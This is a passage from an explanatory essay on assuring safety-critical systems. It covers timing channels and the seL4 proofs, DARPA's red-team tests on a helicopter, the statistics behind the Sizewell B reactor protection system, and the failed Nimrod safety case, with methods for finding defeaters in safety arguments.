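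4. The check fails, and the processor discards x and y. The piece of B stays in the cache.
5. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 possible places in B. Only number 83 is fast.

A proof that this routine never uses an element outside A would be valid, because the processor discards the forbidden read and leaves the registers and memory exactly as the model predicts. A confidentiality proof over the same model would also be valid, since the model contains neither the cache nor a clock. The attacker still obtains the secret, because the proof rests on the false premise that the model includes every way one program can observe another. Checking the proof again would not help, as the deduction contains no mistake.

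Such a leak does not contradict the integrity theorem, since the attacker has only read something, but it can still undermine an argument that relies on integrity. For example, an attacker who reads the key that authenticates commands to a drone can send commands that the drone will accept. Trustworthy Systems has evaluated ways for seL4 to prevent timing channels between domains and is working on a formal account of their correctness. That account will also need a model of hardware features that processor manuals often do not document.

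### Attacks on a helicopter

HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, tested seL4's isolation against deliberate attacks. Its largest aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. DARPA hired a Red Team of professional penetration testers. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that they broke into the original software within an hour and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked.

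The helicopter has a flight computer, which controls the flying, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and runs the camera. Boeing's engineers rebuilt the mission computer in steps. They first put all its software, including Linux, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This step by itself added no security. Next they split the software into isolated parts with narrow channels between them. Then they rewrote the communication, encryption and mission-management parts in Ivory, a language that prevents many memory errors. The camera software stayed on an ordinary Linux system, which everyone expected to have weaknesses.

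In February 2017, the helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, while under attack from its own camera software and from a virus on a USB stick. The Red Team had all the code and documentation, and the organisers had given it full control of the camera's virtual machine. The attack from the camera software was meant to change the helicopter's waypoints and take it into forbidden (simulated) airspace, but it failed and the flight continued safely. DARPA (2025) reports that two test pilots were on board and noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

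This is good evidence for isolation, because the same kind of team had easily defeated the old design and had far more access the second time. It is weaker evidence for the proof, since the engineers had also added Ivory, better encryption and a new architecture, and nobody tested these separately. The flight took place eleven months before the disclosure of Spectre, and the attacks that Cofer and colleagues describe aimed to disable the camera or redirect the helicopter, not to extract keys through timing. DARPA adds that nobody has hacked the system to this day. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's developers, reported that the programme's smaller test aircraft, a quadcopter, also withstood attacks by visitors to the hacker conference DEF CON. Both DARPA and Heiser have a stake in the result, and it is hard to know how many skilled people have tried.

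The security requirements also had limits. The engineers assumed that an attacker could always jam the radio, and that any command from an authorised user was legitimate, even one that would destroy the aircraft. The helicopter's flight computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a comparable proof. The team accepted this because the flight computer connected to the outside world only through the mission computer. The flight computer's safety therefore depended on the isolation within the mission computer.

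HACMS also shows how engineers can connect a proof like seL4's to an assurance case. A tool called Resolute built arguments from a formal description of the aircraft's architecture. The claim that the helicopter executes only unmodified commands from the ground station required one argument that the encryption is correct and another that every command passes through the decryption component. Resolute established the second by tracing every path a message could take in the architecture, and it repeated the search whenever the design changed. The result applies to the running system only if something restricts messages to those paths, and seL4's proofs support the claim that the kernel does so. However, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the link between the theorems and the overall security analysis "remains informal".

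### Where bugs in verified software turned up

Two older studies found that errors outside the proved part are common in other verified software too. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and by disturbing the network and files during tests.

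Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved program to the operating system and the network. Verdi's server, for instance, relied on a single operating-system call to return a client's whole request, so a request that arrived in pieces could crash it. Chapar's servers depended on a reliable network, so a duplicated packet could make an old value overwrite a newer one. Two more bugs were in specifications, and three were in the verification tools. Two of the tool bugs could make a tool accept an incorrect program.

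The proved protocols had no known bugs after more than eight months of searching. Three prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers may have missed bugs, but knowing where the bugs were found is useful for planning tests. The faulty interfaces were a few hundred lines of code, a tiny part of the trusted base, and a test tool focused on them could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers with Csmith, a program that generates random C programs with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If one output differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs in mainstream compilers. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, translated a function so that it evaluated 1 as greater than 255.

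CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, did much better. The team found bugs in its unproved parts, including some that silently produced wrong code. In the proved middle stages, it found none of the errors it had seen in every other compiler. By early 2011, the team had tested the development version of CompCert for about six processor-years and found no wrong translations. Regehr, one of the researchers, later pointed out that confidence in CompCert still depends on its formal models of C and of the x86 processor.

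Both studies describe software that has since changed, and neither gives a failure rate for verified software today. They do give a reason to test the places where proved code meets everything else. The seL4 developers do this by running hundreds of tests for every change to the code, including some that check whether the specification describes what users expect.

Proving a design correct also offers little protection if nobody proves that the code follows it. Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, describes bugs in implementations of Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses. Raft has a formal specification, but programmers can misread it or fill its gaps with wrong assumptions.

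### What a user of seL4 still has to argue

A company that builds a drone on seL4 can cite the proofs as evidence that the kernel enforces the access policy it receives. To conclude that hijacked camera software cannot steer the drone, it also needs to support these claims:

- The product uses a processor and a configuration for which the integrity proof holds, and the compiled kernel is the one that somebody verified.
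- The processor and memory behave as the model predicts at the temperatures and voltages that the drone will meet.
- No device can write over the kernel or another program's memory.
- The access policy on the running system matches the architecture diagram. A real system can contain tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one wrong entry may connect two programs that should be separate. For some configurations, verified tools can set this up automatically.
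- The components that the policy trusts do their job. If the encryption component accepts a forged command, the kernel will correctly deliver it to the autopilot.
- No timing channel reveals the encryption keys, or the keys are useless to anyone who learns them.

A record of the build may be enough to support the first claim. The last claim may need measurements on the actual processor, and a new attack could disprove it after the drone is in service. The company also has to argue that the autopilot is safe when nobody attacks it, because an autopilot with a wrong map can fly into a hill without violating isolation.

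## The Sizewell B reactor: combining code analysis, testing and probability

The developers of line 14 and seL4 set out to prove their programs correct. The program that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, on England's Suffolk coast, has about 100,000 lines, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that it contained no errors. The safety case also needed the probability that the reactor would keep running when it should stop, which a correctness proof does not supply. To support a figure for this probability, Nuclear Electric, the company that built the plant, combined code analysis, tests and a second, much simpler protection system.

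A reactor protection system compares measurements such as temperature, pressure and neutron flux with fixed limits. When a measurement goes out of range, the system trips the reactor by dropping control rods into the core, and it starts pumps and opens valves to limit any damage. A demand is an event that requires a trip, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that the protection system fails when one occurs.

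### Two protection systems

The primary protection system at Sizewell B runs on computers. Wilson's *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station* shows that it has four parallel guardlines whose outputs go to a vote. Voting copes well with a broken sensor or a dead circuit board. It gives little protection against a programming error if all the guardlines run the same program on similar readings, because they will all make the same mistake.

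The secondary protection system is hardwired and needs no software. Either system can trip the reactor by itself, but according to Hansard (1989), the record of the UK Parliament, the primary system protects against all faults and the secondary only against the "less unlikely" ones.

Welbourne, in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, explains how demanding the target is. Many regulators want releases of radioactive material to happen less than once in a million years. Some faults, such as a loss of feedwater, can happen up to ten times a year, so the protection may fail on at most one demand in ten million:

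10 per year × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁶ per year.

ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says that Sizewell B had to meet this figure of 10⁻⁷. Typically 10⁻³ came from the primary system and 10⁻⁴ from the secondary. The primary system may be enough by itself for a rare fault. If the fault occurs once in a thousand years, a failure probability of 10⁻³ again gives 10⁻⁶ per year.

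Multiplying 10⁻³ by 10⁻⁴ is valid only if the two systems fail independently. According to ONR, the justification relied on the secondary system being simple hardware. British Computer Society experts objected in an open letter, reported by The Independent, that the primary system's software was too long and complex to be completely reliable, and suggested upgrading the hardwired secondary system. According to Hansard (1993), the regulator replied that it was already examining every safety issue raised in the letter.

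### Sound production and independent checks

The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), the regulator before ONR, would not consent to the use of the software until Nuclear Electric had made an acceptable safety case. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, from October 1991, the NII wanted excellence of production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing.

ONR still asks for evidence in two parts. "Production excellence" covers the supplier's own work, including its development standards, quality management and tests of every function. "Independent confidence building" is an examination of the finished product by people who did not supply it, preferably with different methods. Strength in one part can reduce what ONR expects of the other, but both have to be sound. If the independent examiners find many faults, the company must correct them and also search its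 production process for similar errors, because the same people and methods produced the rest of the program.

At Sizewell B, the independent checks included a static analysis of the primary system's code with a toolset called MALPAS. Ward (1993), in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System*, uses the word "retrospective" because the analysts worked on existing code, whereas line 14's developers proved each step as they wrote it. MALPAS represents a program as a graph of its possible paths. With it, an analyst can check:

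- the structure, for example whether any statement is unreachable or any loop has no exit
- the use of data, for example whether a path reads a variable before anything has set it
- the flow of information, meaning which inputs can affect each output
- the agreement between the code and its specification, by formal proof.

Suppose the reactor should trip when the pressure is above a limit, and a programmer types "<" where the specification has ">". The first three checks find nothing wrong, because the structure is sound and the trip signal still depends on the pressure. The fourth, the proof, fails and reveals the error. If the specification itself contains the wrong limit and the code matches it, all four checks succeed.

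The NII also wanted to be shown that the code in the computers matched the analysed source code. ONR describes one way to do this by translating the machine code back into a form that allows a mathematical proof of equivalence. The later compiler proofs for seL4 address the same gap between source and machine code. Welbourne puts the effort for the whole demonstration, including reviews and tests, at 250 person-years. That is 2.5 person-years per thousand lines, close to the figure for the seL4 proof, although the seL4 team obtained a complete proof of a much smaller program.

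The NII would consent only if the case was acceptable, and the reactor has been running since the mid-1990s, so the inspectors evidently judged that no remaining finding from the analysis justified withholding consent. Operators have kept using the method. The engineering company Atkins won the contract to verify protection software for the Hinkley Point C reactors, and Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* calls the job the biggest formal proof yet with MALPAS.

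Code analysis can miss errors in the requirements, though. Welbourne cites informal reports that defects found in very high-integrity software during operation come from the requirements about as often as from the implementation. An acceptable safety case also needs upkeep. ONR (2025) assessed the third periodic safety review of Sizewell B and judged 12 of 15 areas adequate, including all the engineering ones, but found that the operator had not re-examined parts of the safety case as thoroughly as good practice requires.

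### How much failure-free testing can show

In the dynamic tests, engineers ran the software on a test harness that fed it random sequences of simulated plant readings, called trajectories, and checked whether it tripped when it should. Such tests can directly produce an estimate of the software's probability of failure.

Suppose the software fails on a fraction p of demands, and the testers draw demands at random in the proportions that occur in service. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If its failure probability is higher than p, the chance is even smaller. After n tests without a failure, the testers can therefore claim a failure probability of at most p with confidence

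1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For 99% confidence, (1 − p)ⁿ must be 0.01, so n ≈ 4.6/p when p is small. For a failure rate per hour, the same calculation gives the number of failure-free hours needed.

| Claim | Confidence | Failure-free operation needed |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10⁻³ per demand | 99% | 4,600 demands |
| At most 10⁻⁴ per demand | 50% | 7,000 demands |
| At most 10⁻⁴ per demand | 99% | 46,000 demands |
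| At most 10⁻⁹ per hour | 99% | 525,000 years |

The test team can simulate 46,000 demands. If each takes five minutes, the tests last about 160 days. Testing cannot practically demonstrate the last row, the usual requirement for an airliner's most critical functions, because the test would take 525 years even with a thousand copies running in parallel. Littlewood and Strigini, and separately Butler and Finelli, set out this limit in 1993. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, quotes Butler and Finelli's figure of 114,000 years, but running that long without a failure would give only 63% confidence in the claim.

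Littlewood and Strigini also showed that if an assessor starts with no view about the failure probability and then sees n demands without a failure, the chance of getting through another n without one is only about one half. The same arithmetic limits what assessors can infer about driverless cars from test mileage.

Canadian engineers ran into this limit at the Darlington plant, which has two computer-based shutdown systems. According to Welbourne, the operator was understood to claim a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴ for each system, and the random tests included about 10,000 successful trips. By the formula, 10,000 successes support a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁴ with 63% confidence, or at most 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ with 99% confidence.

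These figures also depend on the quality of the tests. If one real demand in a hundred is of a kind that the testers left out, and the software fails on all of these, its failure probability is at least 10⁻², however many tests it passes. ONR adds that every test must start with the system in an identical state, and that it can be hard to build an oracle, the reference used to judge whether a test succeeded. If the people who built the oracle misread the requirements in the same way as the programmers, the wrong response will count as a success. If a test fails, the engineers have to correct the software and test the new version.

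ONR considers 10⁻⁴ the lowest failure probability that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system. Sizewell B's primary system needed only 10⁻³, ten times less demanding, but the secondary system had to provide the remaining factor of 10⁻⁴.

### The possibly perfect channel

Two protection systems can each be reliable and still tend to fail together. Suppose that one demand in a hundred is difficult, and that each system fails on a tenth of the difficult demands and on none of the others. Each then has a failure probability of 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³. If the systems fail independently on any given difficult demand, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴. Multiplying their overall failure probabilities would give 10⁻⁶, which is a hundred times too low. Having different teams write the two programs does not remove this problem, because the same demands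 are difficult for both systems.

Littlewood had been involved in assessing the Sizewell B protection system, and he later proposed a way around this. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed it. They call a channel perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however many demands it meets. Nobody can claim this for 100,000 lines of code, but a very simple channel might be perfect. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. Then

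P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB.

The inequality holds because a perfect B never fails, so both channels can fail only if B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B always fails when A does. The equality holds because whether B is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next, so once pA and pB are known, a failure of A on a particular demand gives no information about whether B has a fault. If A fails on one demand in a thousand and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵.

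Littlewood and Rushby suggest thinking of pB as the share of channels with at least one fault, among all those that comparable teams might have built for the same task. This gives a meaning to the probability that one particular channel is perfect, even though that channel either has a fault or doesn't.

In practice, nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. If A fails a test because its designers misunderstood the reactor, the assessor should start to doubt B as well. A shared sensor would also link the channels. Littlewood and Rushby put all such common causes into one term, C, and assume that if a common cause exists, both channels fail on every demand. The bound becomes

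P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB,

where PA and PB are the assessor's estimates of pA and pB, supposing there is no common cause. With C = 10⁻⁵, PA = 10⁻³ and PB = 10⁻², the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving PB to 10⁻⁴ only brings it down to about 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, because C now makes up nearly all of it.

With C at 10⁻⁵, no pair of channels can reach a target like Sizewell B's 10⁻⁷, however good they are. Littlewood and Rushby think an assessor might plausibly put C itself as low as 10⁻⁷, but they chose the larger value to cover any other links between beliefs about the two channels. They also note that the UK nuclear industry has a recommended limit of 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults. The multiplication in the Sizewell B case therefore needs strong evidence that the two systems share almost nothing, including misunderstandings about the plant.

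Littlewood and Povyakalo avoid C by multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. If an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴, the chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 15% (5% + 10%). The assessor can therefore be at least 85% confident that the combined failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. But this leaves up to a 15% chance that it is higher, and the method does not limit how much higher.

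*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, drops the requirement that the simple channel be perfect. It allows a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failure probability is so small that it makes no practical difference. The simple product no longer applies if both channels are complex software. *Conservative bounds for the pfd*, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, derives cautious bounds for this case, but ONR still regards it as an open question whether two such systems can count as independent.

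The second channel can also trip the reactor when nothing is wrong, and ONR treats such false trips as possible starting points for accidents. Aircraft designers accept a similar trade-off when they use a simple run-time monitor as the second channel.

### What a proof adds to belief in perfection

A valid proof does not make pB zero, because perfection also requires the specification to be right. Bayes' rule shows how much difference a proof can make. Suppose an assessor gives a simple channel a 10% chance of being imperfect, and that a proof attempt succeeds for 95% of perfect channels. If it also succeeds for 1% of imperfect ones, a successful proof reduces the chance of imperfection to

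0.1 × 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.1%.

Now suppose that half of the imperfect channels have faults that are also in the specification. The proof succeeds for these channels too, so the chance of imperfection falls only to about 5.5%. The proof is still valid, but it is much weaker evidence that the channel is perfect than it was in the first case.

Rushby lists what can go wrong with a proof and suggests the probability an assessor might allow for each after careful work. He thinks about 10⁻⁴ is feasible for a specification that does not mean what its writers intended, a similar figure for gaps in what the proof covers, and 10⁻⁵ or less for a faulty proof tool. These add up to about 2 × 10⁻⁴. He leaves misunderstood requirements off the list because he expects the requirements of such a simple channel to come straight from the safety case, where an error would undermine much more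 than this one proof. They belong in C in the formula above.

Rushby ranks the dangers from personal experience. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified distributed systems suggest a different order, with unverified connecting code first. A protection channel has simpler connections than a network server, so a ranking based on one may not hold for the other. Both rankings are reasons to test a channel after proving it correct. If the channel fails a test, Littlewood and Rushby want all of it replaced, because the claim that it is perfect is then false.

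Belief in perfection can also reduce the testing that a single system needs. The system's probability of failure is the chance that it is imperfect multiplied by the chance that it fails if it is imperfect. Rushby (2013), in *The Challenge of High-Assurance Software*, points out that ordinary statistical testing in effect sets the first factor to 1. If code analysis justifies a value of 0.1, tests have to support only 10⁻³ for the second factor to reach an overall probability of 10⁻⁴. This takes about 4,600 failure-free demands instead of 46,000. The reduction in testing is justified only if the 0.1 is well founded, and no test of comparable size checks that value.

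### The dispute over numerical confidence

Some researchers want to calculate confidence in a whole assurance case from confidence in its parts. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve such proposals in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017). They varied the proposers' own examples and found that the techniques could give implausible results. They also found little evidence that any of the techniques would work in practice, and recommended further validation before using them to decide whether a critical system may operate.

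Averaging confidence across hazards can hide a missing argument. Suppose a case covers 20 hazards, with a confidence of 0.99 in the argument for each of 19 and no argument for the twentieth. The average is still 0.94. Multiplying the confidence values instead would let an author raise the score by leaving out detail. A detailed case with 100 claims, each at 0.99, scores 0.37, while a crude case with three such claims scores 0.97.

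The inequality for two channels does not have these defects, because it is a theorem about two well-defined events, but Graydon and Holloway's doubts still apply to its inputs. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience assessing probabilities of imperfection and that they have little idea what values assessors would choose. Real data may not determine the right values either. Rushby considers two explanations for the good record of airliner software. Either the development process leaves a chance of imperfection below about 10⁻⁷, or it leaves one of about 10⁻⁴ and heavy testing supplies another factor of 10⁻³. He says he does not know which is true.

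Supporters of numerical estimates reasonably reply that the safety targets are themselves numerical, so anyone who accepts a protection system has already judged it reliable enough, and an explicit calculation lets others challenge that judgement. Rushby adds that there seems to be no way to prove that a hazard analysis is complete, so assessors need some measure of their confidence that it is. A calculation can be useful even with rough inputs. The one above shows that, once C dominates, an engineer gains more by looking for shared causes than by improving the proof of channel B. Large errors in PA and PB would not change that conclusion, but they would invalidate a claim that the total is below 10⁻⁷.

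ONR bases its judgement of software mainly on how it was built and checked, and treats statistical tests as supporting evidence. Where the required probability of failure is below 10⁻⁴, it normally expects a simple hardware-based second system, though it may accept two different computer-based systems after a special analysis of the case. It took a similar approach to a later reactor design that used a computer platform called FirmSys. The design's developer had found significant shortfalls in the platform's production excellence and planned further work to address them. ONR judged that a hardware-based secondary protection system provided adequate diversity.

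## The Nimrod aircraft: an assurance case that missed the hazard

Inspectors had to accept the Sizewell B safety case before the reactor could run. The Royal Air Force (RAF), by contrast, had flown the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, for more than 30 years before work on its safety case began. A year after that work ended, a Nimrod caught fire and exploded because of a hazard that was listed in the safety case but never properly assessed.

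On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled from a tanker aircraft over Afghanistan and turned towards its surveillance area. Eleven minutes after the refuelling, the crew reported a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from under the floor, according to *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew turned towards Kandahar, declared an emergency and began to descend. Their last radio message came five minutes after the first warning. Shortly afterwards, a Harrier pilot flying above them reported that the Nimrod had exploded. All 14 people on board died.

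The fire began in the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment next to a fuel tank. A duct through the bay carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could restart an engine in flight. JPT, a petroleum engineers' magazine, notes that the duct lay close to fuel pipes and passed through the bottom of the bay, where fuel could pool. The crew could not reach the bay, and it had no automatic extinguisher.

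The danger built up over twenty years. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added a second hot-air duct, for a cooling pack, in about 1979, and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989.

The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to examine how the aircraft had come to be flying in this condition, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. In its executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he had no doubt that the hot ducting ignited the fuel. He thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling, with a leaking pipe coupling as the next most likely source. Most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could study it, and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, said that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's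 *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The source of the fuel remains uncertain, but every source that Haddon-Cave considered viable puts fuel in the same bay as the same hot metal, and a safety case had to deal with that combination however the fuel got there.

### What happened to hazard H73

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod case, a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third, and the research company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005 and cost £400,000.

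BAE Systems listed the fire hazard from the hot ducting as H73 but never properly assessed it. The company left 40% of all hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. For many of the open hazards, it only vaguely recommended further work. Haddon-Cave found that at the handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how much remained open. QinetiQ's representatives approved the work without reading any of the reports, and the project team did not read them carefully.

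The project team then classed H73, one of the outstanding hazards, as "Tolerable". Engineers usually base this rating on how severe and how likely an event would be, so a catastrophe can count as tolerable if they think it improbable enough. According to Army Technology, Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the team, told the inquest that the team had made mistakes in the assessment. He said it had graded an explosion in the bay "improbable" when the grade should have been higher, and he called putting fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe a "fundamental design flaw".

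The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave thinks this assumption turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. It also explains why the project team gave the task to a relatively junior person without enough supervision, and why nobody insisted on closing the open hazards. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in the work, and that very few of them knew a safety case existed.

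Thirty years of flying is much weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that refuelling in flight causes a fatal fire once in 5,000 refuelled flights. A fleet would still complete its first 1,000 such flights without a fire with probability 0.82. If refuelling were perfectly safe, the probability would be 1. The Kemeny–Oppenheim measure of how well evidence discriminates between a claim and its negation then comes to

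(1 − 0.82) / (1 + 0.82) ≈ 0.10,

so the clean record would hardly distinguish a safe aircraft from a dangerous one. Much of the Nimrod's record also came from before 1989, when the aircraft did not yet have its permanent refuelling equipment, and the RAF began to use the fleet more intensively in the late 1990s.

In November 2004, while work on the safety case was still going on, the duct to the cooling pack ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave says this should have been a "wake up call", and he concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. H73 is easier to pick out in hindsight than it was in 2004, but a reader of the reports could have seen the problem from the number of hazards still open, without guessing which one would kill somebody. BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) accepted full responsibility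 for failures to follow the company's own procedures and apologised for them.

### Objections to arguing for safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself is at fault. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that asking engineers to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe whatever supports one's existing view. She wanted certifying a system to consist instead of "attempting to show that it is unsafe", in a passage quoted in SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021).

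The SCSC guidance largely accepts the charge and points out that common definitions of a safety case build the bias in. The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that Britain set up in 2010 after the Nimrod review, defines a safety case as a "compelling" case that an aircraft is safe. ONR, the nuclear regulator, instead asks for a description of the hazards and the measures against them, which leaves readers to judge the system's safety for themselves. SCSC wants there to be an argument against the system as well as one for it, because looking only for faults would replace one bias with another. The argument against can go in the same document or in a separate "unsafe case", and the person who accepts the risk should consider both arguments. A safety case whose conclusion is that nobody can yet show the system to be safe is a success by this standard.

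SCSC also describes four biases related to confirmation bias. People examine unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence, misread data to fit the result they expect, ignore bad news, or hold on to an old conclusion when new evidence contradicts it. The last bias may explain why a ruptured duct in 2004 changed so little in a safety case that had been under way for three years. SCSC advises authors to read the underlying evidence themselves instead of relying on its originator's conclusions, and to test all of it equally hard. This is sensible advice, but QinetiQ was already supposed to check the work independently and its people did not open the reports, so someone also needs to make sure that the independent reviewer has done the review.

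*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), by William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues, gives only modest support to the worry about faulty reasoning. It examines three published safety cases, two about European air traffic and one about a Swiss plan to bury radioactive waste in clay. It combines the fallacies found in them with a survey of textbook fallacies, listing 33 in eight groups. These include arguing from ignorance, such as concluding that a hazard does not exist because nobody has found it, and generalising from too small a sample. The "safe anyway" reasoning has something of both. Three cases are too few to show how common such mistakes are, and the study does not show that any of the three systems was dangerous, because a bad argument can still have a true conclusion.

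Leveson's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that most of the literature explains how to write safety cases and very little of it tests whether they prevent accidents. Testing this would be difficult because major accidents are rare, and an industry that adopts safety cases often changes its regulator and working practices at about the same time. The Nimrod does not settle the question, since its safety case became famous because the aircraft crashed. Defenders of safety cases can fairly reply that the alternatives have the same problem, since nobody knows how much of airliner software's good record is due to the standard used to develop it.

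Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable". He recommended keeping them, under the name "Risk Cases", and having the armed forces write them in-house with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted them to be short, having seen diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation that were yards long, and he warned that their complexity gives false comfort. This is one well-informed critic's judgement and can't replace data on accidents. Good advice may also not be enough. From 2001 onwards, as work on the Nimrod case was starting, Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had published much the same criticisms, including the reliance on outside consultants and audits that followed paper trails.

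### Looking for defeaters

Two newer methods try to put the search for faults inside the argument. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University set out the first, eliminative argumentation, in 2015. It takes up an idea of Francis Bacon's, that confidence in a claim should grow as people eliminate reasons to doubt it, and not simply as favourable examples pile up. An author proceeds as follows:

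1. State a claim precisely enough that it could turn out to be false.
2. List the reasons why the claim might be false (rebutting defeaters).
3. For each item of evidence, list the reasons not to trust it (undermining defeaters).
4. For each inference, look for ways in which the premises could be true and the conclusion false (undercutting defeaters).
5. Eliminate each defeater with evidence or further argument, and look for defeaters of that too.
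6. Report every defeater that remains.

Confidence is expressed as the number of defeaters eliminated out of the number identified, such as three out of five. This is not a probability, and like other numerical confidence scores, it depends on how finely someone divides the doubts. The list of remaining defeaters is more useful than the count. Goal Structuring Notation has since gained a similar feature. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes this "dialectic extension", which lets a reviewer draw a counter-argument against any part of a diagram and mark that part as defeated.

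Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 makes defeaters part of a stricter system. It allows only five kinds of step. Concretion turns a vague claim into a precise one. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, such as the drawing of an aircraft for the aircraft itself. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, and calculation derives one quantity from others. Evidence incorporation moves from a record, such as a test log, to a claim about what the record means. Each step needs its own side claim. In the substitution example, it would be that the aircraft still matches its drawing.

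Once there is a draft, the authors and reviewers try to defeat it. If a defeater is right, they have to change the argument or the system. Otherwise, they keep the refutation in the case so that the next reviewer can check it instead of starting again. They stop when they believe that no credible new information would change the decision, which Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasibility. In practice some doubts always remain, and the authors have to list them and argue that the risk they carry is acceptable.

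### The Nimrod claim, reworked

In effect, the project team claimed that H73 was tolerable. The first step is concretion, which means making the claim precise: "On a Nimrod MR2 as flown in 2004, including flights with air-to-air refuelling, a fire starting on the hot ducting in the No. 7 tank dry bay will destroy an aircraft less than once in a set number of flying hours." The RAF would have to supply the number.

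Such a fire destroys the aircraft only if fuel reaches the ducting, the ducting ignites it and nobody puts the fire out. This suggests a decomposition into three barriers, any one of which would be enough if it were reliable:

| Claim about a barrier | Defeater | What people could know in 2004 | What could eliminate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel does not reach the ducting | Pipe couplings leak | The fleet had a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s | Moving the couplings out of the bay |
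| Fuel does not reach the ducting | Fuel overflows during refuelling in the air | The equipment was there, but the main evidence emerged after the crash | Tests of where the fuel goes, or a ban on refuelling in the air |
| The ducting cannot ignite fuel | Part of the hot metal, at up to 400 °C, is exposed | An inspection of the bay could show it | Insulation without gaps, or no hot air in flight |
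| The ducting cannot ignite fuel | A duct ruptures | It happened on XV227 that November | New ducts, with a limit on their age |
| Somebody or something puts the fire out | The bay has no extinguisher and the crew cannot reach it | The drawings showed it | An extinguisher |

The last defeater is true, so the third barrier does not exist, and nobody had eliminated the defeaters for the other two. Citing the 30 years of flying to argue that the hazard was still tolerable would be an evidence-incorporation step, and it would need the side claim that past flights were like future ones. The aircraft and its use had both changed, which provides an undercutting defeater.

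The table was written with hindsight, especially its second row. But even an analyst who had never thought of overflowing fuel would have had to consider leaking couplings, which alone were reason enough to keep the claim open. Most of the possible remedies are changes to the aircraft or to how people use it. One such change was to stop air-to-air refuelling of the type, which FlightGlobal reported happened in November 2007 after another Nimrod suffered a major fuel leak in mid-air.

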